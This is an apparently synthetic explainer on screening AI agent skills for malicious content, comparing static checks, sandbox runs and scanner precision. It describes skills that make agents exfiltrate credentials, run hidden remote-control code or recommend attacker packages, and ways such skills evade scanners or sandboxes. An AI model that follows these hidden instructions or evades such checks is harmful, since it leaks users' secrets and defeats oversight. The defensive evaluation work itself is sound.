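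The risk level is critical if the code contains a chain that downloads something and then saves or runs it, encodes data and sends it, sends system settings in bulk, or runs code received from the network. Otherwise, the level is the highest severity among the most telling undeclared capabilities, the flagged combinations and the high-risk chains. If the evidence comes only from prose and includes fewer than two indicators, the level cannot exceed medium.

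The invoice formatter would be rated critical because it uses credentials without declaring it. A comment in the script claiming that the key is needed to "verify invoice numbers" might change the model judge's verdict, but it would not affect the rule.

Wu and colleagues describe a real case in which the override was needed. A skill for editing presentations declared only that it would read, write and list files. One line of a long script decoded and ran a hidden program that tried every 30 seconds to give an outsider remote control of the computer. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, labelled the skill safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled it safe, describing the code evaluation, encoding and compression as "all necessary for its core functionality". The rule caught the skill because its code evaluation and encoding were undeclared and together matched the pattern for a hidden program.

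One weakness of the comparison is that BIV records the type of sink but not the destination. Suppose an honest version of the invoice formatter uses the key to log in to the company's own payment system, and its author forgot to mention this. BIV would produce the same sets and the same chain as for the original, so a reviewer would have to look up the address to tell the two apart.

If the dishonest author added a sentence to the description disclosing that the skill sends the payment key to an outside server, the undeclared set would be empty, but the chain would remain as evidence. NVIDIA advises developers to resolve an undeclared capability by updating the permissions or removing the behaviour. For this skill, only removal would be acceptable, because the billing team has no reason to send its key to a stranger, even if the description discloses it.

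### Mismatches in 49,943 skills

Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's public registry in early 2026. They found 250,706 mismatches, and 80.0% of the skills had at least one that fitted their categories. Including mismatches that fitted no category and counting skills with the same name separately raises the share to 91.0%. Slightly over half of the mismatches, 135,187, were undeclared capabilities. Another 72,042 were unused declarations in skills that contained no code, so BIV had only prose to analyse.

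Most public skills thus have at least one mismatch, so blocking every skill that has one would block most of the registry. It is more useful to know why a mismatch exists. Wu and colleagues classified the causes of 163,754 mismatches and attributed 81.1% to oversight, including 8,004 ambiguous cases, and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The most common single cause was documentation error, at 38.2%, while credential theft accounted for 8.2%.

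The adversarial share of undeclared capabilities varied greatly by family:

| Family | Share classified as adversarial |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 96% |
| Credentials | 56% |
| Network | 37% |
| Processes | 12% |
| Files | 10% |

These are percentages of mismatches, so they do not mean that 56% of skills with undeclared access to credentials are malicious. Combinations of capabilities were often stronger warning signs than single capabilities. The classifier labelled as adversarial 90% of the mismatches involving hidden code and 86% of those involving download-and-run chains. Undeclared transfers from one file to another were an exception, at 8%, because ordinary data processing also moves data between files.

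An automated classifier assigned all the intent labels, and nobody ran the skills to confirm them. Fixed rules assigned 45.9% of the labels and a language model assigned the rest. The first rule labels any instruction-level capability as hijacking of the agent's instructions, which is an adversarial category. The 96% figure therefore largely reflects how the classifier defines these capabilities, and is weak evidence of what the skills' authors intended. One of the five instruction-level capabilities is acting silently, and Sanko and Tian found that many authors, simply for convenience, tell agents not to stop and ask. Another rule labels access to credentials combined with outgoing network traffic as credential theft, so it could easily mislabel the honest version of the invoice formatter.

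The evidence that the capabilities themselves are present is stronger. Two people independently examined 150 mismatches without seeing the classifier's output. In the 122 cases where both reached a definite answer, the recorded evidence supported BIV's claim between 87.7% and 97.5% of the time, depending on how their disagreements are counted. In a separate check, two language models upheld only 61.1% of BIV's capability claims on average, but they disagreed with each other on nearly a third of the decisions.

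Based on the results, Wu and colleagues suggest sending the 5.0% of skills with multi-stage attack chains to a mandatory security review, giving another 16.8% a review in context, and asking developers to correct the documentation for 57.9%. Unit 42's earlier post about the scan, *Trust No Skill*, put the last group at 72.5% and also differs on other figures; where they differ, the paper's numbers are the ones to use.

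Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, give another reason for caution about counting mismatches. They confirmed 1,182 contradictions in 575 skills, mostly about whether the skills worked as documented, and then tested 49 of them on tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed by following the faulty material in 30% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%, so the same defects affected one agent more than the other. Their audit tool ignores undeclared capabilities by default because these are usually harmless. That suits a reliability study, but a security scanner with the same setting would miss the stolen key in the invoice formatter.

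### How well BIV detects malicious skills

Wu and colleagues tested BIV's verdicts on 404 malicious skills and 502 benign ones. BIV found 375 of the malicious skills, a recall of 0.928, and wrongly flagged 11 of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. Its F1 score was 0.949 out of 1. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

The researchers generated 360 of the malicious skills using the published methods of two other benchmarks, and only 44 came from real attacks. BIV found 28 of those 44 and raised 10 false alarms on the 410 benign skills in the same part of the test, for an F1 score of 0.68.

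| Method | All malicious skills found (of 404) | All false alarms (of 502) | Real malicious skills found (of 44) | False alarms in the real-world part (of 410) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 140 | 91 | 17 | 68 |
| Model judge alone | 278 | 3 | 14 | 2 |
| BIV | 375 | 11 | 28 | 10 |

The judge alone and BIV's judge were the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the difference in their results comes from BIV's structured evidence and override. Together, these doubled the number of real attacks found but added eight false alarms. That is worthwhile for most organisations, but BIV still missed 16 of 44 real attacks. The real-world result is a better guide to what a buyer should expect than the overall score.

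Forty-four skills are too few for a precise estimate. Most of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed were no longer available. Wu and colleagues retrieved 56 and discarded 12 as possibly mislabelled, leaving 44. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, BIV found 38 of the 44, although its overall F1 score was almost unchanged at 0.946. The choice of judge may therefore affect the detection of real attacks more than it affects the overall scores.

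### Checking an alarm before reporting it

BIV's override protects against a judge that is too lenient. Gandhi and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, scanners that raise too many alarms. Their Local Analysis module applies five checks to each skill: pattern rules, data-flow tracing, a check on where the skill installs software from, a comparison of declared and inferred capabilities, and the model's review of the instructions. Each check can flag a possible concern, but none can end the examination by marking the skill safe.

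In a separate validation step, a language model then receives each concern and the relevant excerpts, with line numbers. It checks whether the concern meets the team's three conditions for a weakness: it is a working part of the skill, outside content can steer it, and the result goes beyond what the user authorised.

The model must quote evidence for each condition, and the scanner checks the quotations against the files. If none of the quotations match, the scanner rejects the concern even if the model accepted it.

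Gandhi and colleagues measured the effect on 390 positive and 166 benign cases from a benchmark called SkillTrustBench, with validation applied to each skill package as a whole. The figures are averages over five runs, apart from those for the rules, which give the same result every time:

| Configuration | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks only | 68.2% | 27.7% |
| Model review only | 94.2% | 6.9% |
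| Both | 96.5% | 33.5% |
| Both, with validation | 96.0% | 4.6% |
| Model review with validation | 95.8% | 4.6% |

Validation reduced the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6% (from about 56 benign skills to about eight), while missing about two more dangerous skills. Most of those false alarms came from the fixed checks. The last row shows that the scanner would have done almost as well on this benchmark without the fixed checks, which raised recall by only 0.2 percentage points once validation was in place. They are still useful because they are fast and produce evidence that a person can verify, but these results give little reason to run them without a model.

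Local Analysis had a recall of 95.05% and a false-positive rate of 7.06% on the full benchmark of 5,520 skills. On 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench, half of them malicious, it had a recall of 91.0% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%.

The scanner reported 59 findings in popular repositories, of which 53 were confirmed. Model review produced 40 of the 59, data-flow tracing 17 and pattern rules two. The comparison of declared and inferred capabilities produced none, whereas BIV's figure was 80.0%. The scanner's comparison covers only four broad capabilities, runs only when a skill has an explicit declaration, and reports a mismatch only if it passes validation, while BIV reports every difference it finds.

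Nobody knows how many weaknesses the scanner missed in those repositories. When the analysts checked 52 of the skills by hand, they found nine weaknesses, eight of which the scanner had also found. All 52 came from repositories where it had already found something, so its recall elsewhere could be lower. The scanner also leaves out concerns when the validating model's verdict is uncertain. For a skill that will have access to a payment system, it would be safer to have a person review those concerns.

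### Attacks spread across files

One reason to read a skill's files together is that mixed attacks are split between instructions and code. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for diagnosing connection problems. Each file looks reasonable by itself, but the instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a remote server.

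The MalSkills scanner extracts sensitive operations from all of a skill's files and joins them in one graph that shows what data each operation uses and where that data goes next. Rules and a language model then look for harmful sequences in the graph. On 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, MalSkills had a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Without the language model's reasoning, the false-positive rate rose to 49%. Without the rule-based extraction, recall fell to 27%, so the rules contribute far more in this design than they do in Local Analysis.

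The researchers also scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. MalSkills flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 230 came from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, where they made up 0.6% of the 37,858 skills scanned. BIV's classifier labelled 8.8% of the same registry as malicious, about 14 times that rate. The two teams collected their skills at different times, and MalSkills certainly missed some attacks, but a gap this large suggests that manual review would overturn many of BIV's labels.

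### The cost of reading everything

Locate-and-Judge, the detector in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, reduces how much text a judge has to read. It splits a skill's instructions into sections such as paragraphs, lists and code blocks. A small language model reads the whole text, and the detector measures how much attention the model gives each section, meaning how strongly that section influences the model's processing. A larger model then judges whether any of the five highest-ranking sections is malicious. The idea is that an instruction must attract a model's attention to work.

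In a scan of 134,934 skills, Locate-and-Judge reduced the judge's input from 1,878 tokens per skill to 660, a factor of 2.84 rather than the order of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract. The estimated cost of the whole scan fell from $76 to $34. Few organisations would notice a $42 saving, so accuracy is the better argument for the method. Of 131 skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious, Locate-and-Judge had flagged 109, while the same judge reading the full text had flagged 81. The longer text apparently made the judge more likely to miss short harmful passages. Since the 131 came only from skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged, the comparison leaves out attacks that both missed.

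Reviewers examined 359 flagged skills, but the reported precision of 83% excludes 121 they could not agree on and 80 tools built for offensive security work. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would be 47%. Locate-and-Judge also does not target scripts outside SKILL.md, so it could easily miss the invoice formatter, whose instructions may be harmless.

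## Running a skill in a sandbox before import

Reading a skill's files shows what it could do, but not which instructions an agent will follow or which parts of the code will run. To find out, an organisation can run the skill in a sandbox. It installs the skill in an isolated environment with false data, gives an agent a task that calls for the skill, and records what happens.

### What a sandbox run records

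*The Devil Wears Markdown*, which Truong-Le and colleagues published in November 2026, describes a typical sandbox. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 uses the skill inside a container, a sealed-off environment on a larger machine, from an account without administrator rights. The sandbox collects four kinds of evidence:

- the commands and other actions that the agent carried out or refused
- system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program
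- network traffic, including the addresses contacted
- file changes, which show up when the tester compares snapshots from before and after the run

These records can reveal more than the agent's own account. When the invoice formatter's script sends the payment key to a stranger, the agent may report only that it formatted three invoices. The system calls would still show the script opening the key file, and the network record would show a connection to an address unrelated to the invoices.

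The run has to include an agent, because a skill's written instructions can cause harm even if none of its scripts do. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a sandbox in which an agent receives ordinary user requests and has access to fake credentials that are unique to each run. If one of these credentials appears in an outgoing message, the tester knows which skill took it. Guo and colleagues trace every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and ignore traffic between the agent and its model provider. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox that also decrypts network traffic to inspect what a skill sends out.

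### Instructions, blocked actions and completed actions

A run can produce three kinds of evidence about the same theft. An instruction to act is text in the skill that tells the agent to send the payment key to an outsider. A blocked action is a step that the agent or the sandbox stopped. A completed action is a step confirmed by system records, such as a message containing the key leaving the machine.

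Sandbox results are easy to misread, especially when the evidence comes from the agent's own words. An agent's report that it refused to send credentials does not show that anything tried to send them. Truong-Le and colleagues count such a statement as evidence of dangerous intent only if they can trace it to an instruction in the skill's files. If a script fails because software is missing, the failure shows only that the sandbox was incomplete.

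Researchers disagree about whether a blocked action is enough to class a skill as malicious. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) uses four verdicts: benign executed, harmful blocked, harmful executed and uncertain. One test skill was described as a tool for tidying up reports. The agent read its helper script, found code that would send the agent's login file to an outside address, and refused to run it. The sandbox recorded no network request, but Lan and Xiao still classed the skill as malicious, with the verdict "harmful blocked". In a test of 100 skills, their method caught 44 of the 50 malicious ones and wrongly flagged four of the 50 benign ones.

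*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) flags a skill only for a completed action that the skill caused, that its files explain, and that the advertised task did not need. To establish the cause, the system runs the same task from the same starting point with and without the skill, and discards any effect that occurs both times. Without this comparison, a skill could be wrongly blamed when a billing agent reads the payment key, which the agent might do during ordinary work.

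Averaged over two benchmarks, SkillSentry wrongly flagged 3.2% of harmless skills. The rate rose to 10% without the comparison run, and to 34% when the system no longer checked that actions had been completed. Many of the rates in this experiment are round numbers, such as 4%, 8% and 50%, which suggests small samples. Even so, the increase to 34% is large enough to take seriously.

Lan and Xiao's rule is better for deciding whether to import a skill, because a skill that one agent refuses to follow may still do harm when another agent runs it. An organisation that wants to say publicly that a skill stole data needs the stricter standard.

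### Turning the evidence into a score

Truong-Le and colleagues propose a three-stage framework that begins with static analysis, using 58,674 pattern rules. Each rule has a low, medium or high severity, and a match serves only as supporting evidence.

The second stage is a single sandbox run of up to 300 seconds. The agent has instructions to use the skill with harmless dummy inputs and to prefer safe steps such as tests and dry runs. It must skip anything that would use real credentials, send private data out or run unknown code from the internet, and record what it skipped and why. Much of the evidence against a malicious skill consists of blocked instructions, because the sandbox is designed to prevent the harm.

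Fixed rules then combine related observations into patterns, such as a download followed by an attempt to run the downloaded file. Each pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The framework multiplies this by a number that reflects the quality of the evidence, and sets limits on some of the results:

| Evidence | Multiplier | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A security-related statement with no concrete source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
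| Weak supporting evidence that the run did not confirm | 0.50 | At most 25 |
| An intention that nobody carried out, without a sufficient source | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| An intention tied to a specific file, command, path or piece of code | 0.70 | None |
| A dangerous instruction in the skill that the agent safely blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| An action observed during the run | 1.00 | None |
| An observed action that several independent records support | 1.15 | None |

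No single signal can exceed 100, and a high-risk malicious action that the sandbox observes directly scores 100. The framework combines the signals as follows:

score = min(100, strongest signal + 0.1 × sum of the other signals + bonus)

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15, depending on how many independent groups of evidence support the finding. There is no bonus if the run has already recorded a malicious action being carried out.

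Suppose the invoice formatter's author had put the theft in SKILL.md, as an instruction to send the payment key to an outside address. The sandbox agent blocks it, so this high-severity signal scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. The file also contains a command to download and run a program from another address. The agent never reaches it, but the exact text is in the skill, so the command scores 100 × 0.70 = 70. With an assumed bonus of 5, the total is 85 + (0.1 × 70) + 5 = 97.

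Truong-Le and colleagues call the score a heuristic summary, "not a calibrated probability", so it does not mean that the skill has a 97% chance of being malicious. They did not test how different multipliers or limits would change the results. The framework's threshold for malicious behaviour is 35, so the blocked instruction would have been enough without the second signal or the bonus.

The score is also a poor measure of severity. A blocked dangerous instruction can score at most 100 × 0.85 = 85, and the minimum raises every lower result to 85, so all such instructions score the same. A medium-severity action that the agent completed scores only 70. An organisation could use the score to decide which skills need attention, but should not use it to rank them.

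In the third stage, language models interpret the evidence. A planner model reads the rule matches and the sandbox evidence and assigns questions to smaller models, which can also consult reports of known attacks. An evaluator model compares their findings with the skill's stated purpose. It gives a verdict and its own risk score, and must cite the skill's files or the records of the run. Strong evidence can end the process early. If the case is still unresolved after three rounds, the framework refers it to a person, but none of the 140 skills in the team's test reached that point.

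### How much the sandbox evidence helped

The test used 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Truong-Le and colleagues gave the same reasoning models different combinations of evidence:

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills found (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and rule matches | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
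| Content, rule matches and sandbox evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Sandbox evidence made the largest difference. With it, the models found nine more malicious skills, and false alarms fell from 21 to five. Rule matches alone made the models far too reluctant to call a skill malicious, but combined with sandbox evidence they helped find five more malicious skills.

One of the five false alarms came from a skill called research-lookup. Its instructions included a command that downloads and runs a vendor's installer, and its code used an API key to log in to the service it was built for. The sandbox score was only 27.5, which is what two weak signals at the 25-point limit would produce. This evidence correctly suggested that the skill was benign, but the models misinterpreted it. The evaluator gave the skill a risk score of 92 and called it malicious, in a report that also described the installation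 command as benign.

The test may make sandboxes look more effective than they are. Half of the malicious skills in the team's full collection came from MalSkillBench, and most of the skills there had already passed a check in a similar sandbox. The team also ran each skill only once, so the test doesn't show how much the results would vary if the agent tried different steps. On the other hand, the team had not independently checked two-thirds of the benign skills in the collection, so some of the apparent false alarms could be correct.

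### Following decoy data to its destination

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, a detector that monitors what happens to sensitive data. It reaches its verdict by applying two fixed rules rather than relying on a model's output.

When a skill tries to read a sensitive file outside its own folder, the sandbox supplies a unique marker instead of the contents. If the invoice formatter's script tries to read the payment key, it gets a marker, so the real key is never at risk. SkillDetonate then follows the marker through files, the agent's messages and running programs. If a program reads marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file that the program writes afterwards, so it can follow the data even after a program compresses or encrypts it.

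The confidentiality rule forbids sending marked data to any outside address the organisation has not approved. The integrity rule forbids the skill from writing outside approved folders and from installing or running programs from untrusted sources. Unlike BIV, the confidentiality rule considers where the data goes. An honest invoice formatter that logs in to the company's own payment system would pass if the company had approved that address, and the dishonest one would fail.

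On a benchmark called SkillJect, SkillDetonate detected 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless ones (2%). When Ji and colleagues turned off the data tracking, detection hardly changed, but the false-positive rate rose to 16%. Without tracking, a skill that reads a private file and separately uses the network looks much like one that sends the file over the network.

The detector also caught 87% of 622 real-world malicious skills. Guo and colleagues had collected 703, but the team removed 81 whose harm it could not reproduce in a Linux sandbox. If all 81 counted as misses, the rate would be about 77%. This test included no harmless skills, so it did not measure the false-positive rate.

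Cisco's file-reading scanner found 98.6% of the same 622 skills in their original form, so a sandbox run should not replace a file scan. But Ji and colleagues also showed that attackers can rewrite malicious skills so that scanners that only read files miss most of them, while SkillDetonate's detection rate changes little.

### The argument that harm must show in behaviour

Ji and colleagues argue that an attacker can disguise a skill's text but cannot avoid the actions the attack requires. A skill that steals credentials has to read them and send them somewhere. One that installs malware has to create or run a program, and one that destroys data has to change or delete files. All these actions go through the operating system, where a monitor can record them.

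The argument is sound for this kind of harm, but only if the harm occurs during the run. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares the problem to logic bombs, programs that behave normally when inspected and act only on a specific trigger. An invoice formatter that stole the key only when it processed an unusually large invoice would look harmless in a test with small ones. Some malware also checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them.

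Testers can respond by reading the files first and creating the conditions that seem to trigger the code. SkillSentry does this by adding a decoy suited to the suspected behaviour, such as a fake credential or private file. One skill stated that it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put fake files in the folder and ran the task without giving confirmation. The skill deleted the files anyway, but they stayed in place when the agent did the task without the skill. A model judge that had only read the skill accepted the claim that it would wait for confirmation.

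Without guidance from the files, SkillSentry found only 8% of the malicious skills in one benchmark and 4% in another, compared with 96% and 95% for the full system. But a tester can create only the conditions that the files reveal, so the run may miss a trigger that depends on a future message from an outside server.

### Paths the agent does not take

Even without a hidden trigger, the agent may not reach the harmful step. In most of the real-world skills that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. Other missed skills needed a working outside server, a key or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 900-second limit.

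If the detector counts only completed actions, a more cautious agent can make a dangerous skill look safer. An organisation whose billing agent runs on a less cautious model could then import the skill and suffer the harm that the sandbox agent avoided. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, however suspicious. Until such agents are available, it makes sense to test a skill with the model that will use it, repeat the run with different requests, and report blocked instructions as well as completed actions.

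*From Instructions to Exploits* assigns each suspected behaviour one of three outcomes. "Confirmed" means the run reached the suspicious step and the records support the predicted harm. "Refuted" means the run reached the step with complete monitoring and the harm did not occur. Everything else is "inconclusive", including a refusal, a timeout or a skill that the agent never activated.

If the sandbox agent formats an invoice itself without running the invoice formatter's script, the result for the stolen key is inconclusive. Reporting only "no malicious activity" would be true but misleading. SkillSentry has a similar verdict, "unresolved". Lan and Xiao warn that passing their tests does not prove a skill safe.

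### Harm that leaves only words

Some harm never shows up in system records. When Guo and colleagues checked the malicious skills they had generated, the typical code attack matched seven expected signs in the records and the typical mixed attack matched six. Attacks that used only instructions left no trace in the system calls, so a language model had to judge the agent's replies. SkillDetonate's test on SkillJect excluded attacks that work by deceiving people because they were outside its scope.

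*Trust Me, Import This* studies skills that lead a coding agent to recommend a software package of the attacker's choice during ordinary programming work. During a sandbox run, the agent may do nothing except write that recommendation. The damage can be serious, but it comes later, if a developer follows the advice and installs the package.

A billing agent faces a similar problem if an invoice formatter replaces the bank account number on each invoice with the attacker's. The skill reads invoices and saves formatted copies, which matches its description. It accesses no secrets and contacts no outside address, so neither of SkillDetonate's rules would catch it. A tester would have to compare the invoices before and after formatting and know which details the skill may change.

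### The cost of each run

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, while Cisco's scanner took 21 seconds on the same test. SkillSentry averaged 119 seconds on a sample of 200 skills, and its models read about 188,000 tokens per skill, partly because every test involves four runs. In the framework of Truong-Le and colleagues, model reasoning takes a median of 109 seconds on top of a sandbox run of up to 300 seconds.

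An organisation that imports ten skills can easily run each one in a sandbox first. This would be harder for a registry. At 153 seconds per skill, one machine would need about four months to run the 68,096 skills that were on ClawHub in July, although many machines could share the work. Updates and repeated runs would add to the total.

Whether the sandbox is worth the extra time depends on how well the alternative performs. Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with Skill Vetter, a set of instructions for having a model judge read the whole skill. On MalSkillBench, the better version of Skill Vetter took 18 seconds per skill. It found 98.7% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless ones, while SkillSentry found 94.7% and wrongly flagged 2.3%, so the sandbox was hardly worth the extra time there. On SkillTrustBench, the same judge found about as many malicious skills as SkillSentry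 but wrongly flagged 49% of the harmless ones, compared with 4%. For every 100 harmless skills, the sandbox would need about 2.7 more hours of machine time and would spare reviewers about 45 false alarms.

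## How often scanners are right, and what an alarm is worth

Most of the detection rates given so far come from researchers testing their own detectors. Guo and colleagues ran nine scanners written by other people, in 12 configurations, on the 3,944 malicious skills in MalSkillBench and on 4,000 harmless ones. They took the harmless skills from ClawHub, starting with the most downloaded, because false alarms about popular skills affect the most users and attackers most often imitate those skills.

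| Scanner | Recall | False alarms (of 4,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |

The first three scanners use a language model to read the instructions and scripts together. They find most attacks, but they also flag many legitimate skills that install helper programs, run commands or request access keys. Snyk's scanner and VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, respond only to explicit signs such as known malware. They raise few false alarms but miss most attacks.

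Recall means little without the false-positive rate. Guo and colleagues also tried Attention Tracker, a defence against prompt injection, which flagged all 7,944 skills, so its recall was 100% but its alarms carried no information. Skill Security Scan, a rule-based tool, did worse. It flagged 8.7% of the malicious skills and 21% of the harmless ones, so a skill it flagged was less likely to be malicious than one it passed.

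Sentry's scanner ran with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Cisco's and Tencent's ran with GPT-5.4-mini, so some of the difference may come from the models. VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate its usual rate, because every harmless skill had already passed ClawHub's own screening, which uses VirusTotal. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills that were on the registry at the end of May. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 of them, or 7.7%, and the registry's automated review judged only 150 of those to be malicious.

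### Attacks made only of instructions

AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those made only of instructions. For Cisco's scanner, recall fell from 96.5% to 83.1% with a model and from 46.9% to 18.7% without one. Recall for Sentry's scanner barely changed, from 99.8% to 97.6%. These results show a collapse only in weaker detectors, although the paper's abstract says that the strongest one "collapses" on instruction attacks.

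An attack in code usually contains something specific to find, such as a web address or a command, but an attack in prose may not. Harmless skills also give the agent a role, set its goals and prescribe how it should answer, so the scanner has to judge whether those instructions serve the advertised task. For example, a skill for comparing supplier quotes might tell the agent to describe one supplier as the most reliable. That could be the company's own view or an advertisement written by an outsider. AI-Infra-Guard detected 35.8% of attacks that insert biased or false content into an agent's answers, and Cisco's scanner with a model detected 32.1%.

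### Why VirusTotal does so well on real attacks

VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% when Guo and colleagues scored only the 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. The change in sample accounts for the entire difference. Of the 703 skills, 609 delivered malware, usually through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught three of the 33 skills that stole credentials and three of the 18 that sent files to an outsider.

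Snyk's scanner improved from 28.7% to 77.2% for a similar reason, since it inspects the software a skill asks the user to install. AI-Infra-Guard fell from 86.6% to 74.0% because many of the real skills contained only a short description and the name of a fake package, which left its model little to analyze.

Neither score predicts what an organisation will face, because the real sample mostly reflects two prolific accounts and the generated sample spreads attacks evenly over 108 types, which attackers are unlikely to do. A buyer learns more from recall for each kind of attack. For example, VirusTotal detects known malware well but is very poor at catching a script that quietly reads a payment key.

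### When harmless skills draw more alerts

Some scanners return a list of alerts and leave the user to decide how many are too many. *The Devil Wears Markdown* tested whether the number of alerts separates malicious skills from harmless ones. The test covered Cisco's scanner and two general-purpose tools: Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, which looks for backdoors in software packages, and YARA, which matches files against malware signatures.

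| Tool | Mean alerts, harmless skills | Mean alerts, malicious skills | Threshold | Malicious skills found (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 11.7 | 6.3 | 6 alerts | 26 | 17 |
| YARA | 105.8 | 60.1 | 11 alerts | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco, rules only | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1 alert | 73 | 33 |

The two general-purpose tools raised nearly twice as many alerts on the average harmless skill as on the average malicious one. A few skills with very high alert counts account for much of this gap. One harmless skill drew 814 YARA alerts, but the median was 55 for harmless skills and 54.5 for malicious ones. Large skills probably draw more alerts because they contain more text to match.

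No threshold can make a count like this useful. Truong-Le and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of 560 skills. If one picked a malicious and a harmless skill from that set at random, the malicious one would have the higher YARA count about 47% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 49% for OSS-Detect-Backdoor and 72% for Cisco's scanner.

### One scanner, three results

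Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, scores very differently across studies. Wu and colleagues used one component of the scanner as their rule-based comparison for BIV.

| Study | Malicious and harmless skills | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 and 4,000 | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 404 and 502 | 35% | 18.1% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 and 60 | 91% | 55% |

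The threshold probably explains much of the difference. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if it drew even one alert. Such a low threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, as the table shows. The samples and scanner versions also differed. About a third of MalSkillBench is instruction-only attacks, which Cisco's rules rarely catch, while Truong-Le and colleagues took half of their malicious skills from a separate collection by the security company Datadog. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

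Adding a language model also had inconsistent effects. It raised recall by 57 points in the test by Guo and colleagues. When Truong-Le and colleagues added a much smaller model, Qwen3:8B, the number of malicious skills detected fell from 73 to 68 and false alarms rose from 33 to 40. A vendor who quotes a recall figure should therefore also state the false-positive rate, threshold, model and sample. Even then, an organisation would do well to test the scanner on skills it already knows before relying on it.

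### How the base rate changes the value of an alarm

Sentry's scanner had a precision of 80.5% on MalSkillBench, where half the skills were malicious. Its precision would be much lower on a registry, where malicious skills are far rarer.

Suppose an organisation scans 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious. That makes 100 malicious skills and 9,900 harmless ones. With the recall of 0.91 and false-positive rate of 0.55 that Truong-Le and colleagues measured for Cisco's rules, the results would be:

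- malicious skills flagged: 0.91 × 100 = 91
- harmless skills flagged: 0.55 × 9,900 = 5,445
- precision: 91 ÷ (91 + 5,445) = 1.6%

Reviewers would have to examine about 61 flagged skills to find one that is malicious. BIV, with a recall of 0.928 and a false-positive rate of 2.2%, would flag 93 malicious skills and 217 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 30%, so reviewers would have to examine three or four flagged skills to find a malicious one.

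The next table repeats the calculation for two other base rates. The lower one, 0.16%, is the share of skills in two registries that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The higher one, 12%, is roughly the malicious share on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

| Scanner | Precision at 0.16% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 18% |
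| Sentry, with a model (Guo and colleagues) | 0.7% | 4.1% | 36% |
| BIV (Wu and colleagues) | 6.4% | 30% | 85% |

A BIV alarm would probably be false in an ordinary month but true during a campaign. These figures optimistically assume that each scanner performs as well on a registry as it did in its test. If BIV's rates on real attacks applied, about 21% of its alarms would be true at a 1% base rate.

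Results from actual registries are in the same range. Liu, Chen and colleagues estimate that Cisco's scanner had a precision of at most 1.1% on their 98,380 skills, even assuming it caught all 157 confirmed attacks. The true figure could be somewhat higher if the researchers missed malicious skills among the others it flagged.

The calculation has a shorter form that makes scanners easier to compare. An alarm multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by the recall divided by the false-positive rate:

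odds after an alarm = odds before × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

At a 1% base rate, the odds that a skill is dangerous are 1 to 99 before scanning. An alarm from Cisco's rules multiplies those odds by about 1.7, one from Sentry's scanner by 4.2, and one from BIV by 42. Halving BIV's false-positive rate would double its multiplier. Raising its recall to 100% would increase the multiplier by only about 8%, though it would still prevent attacks.

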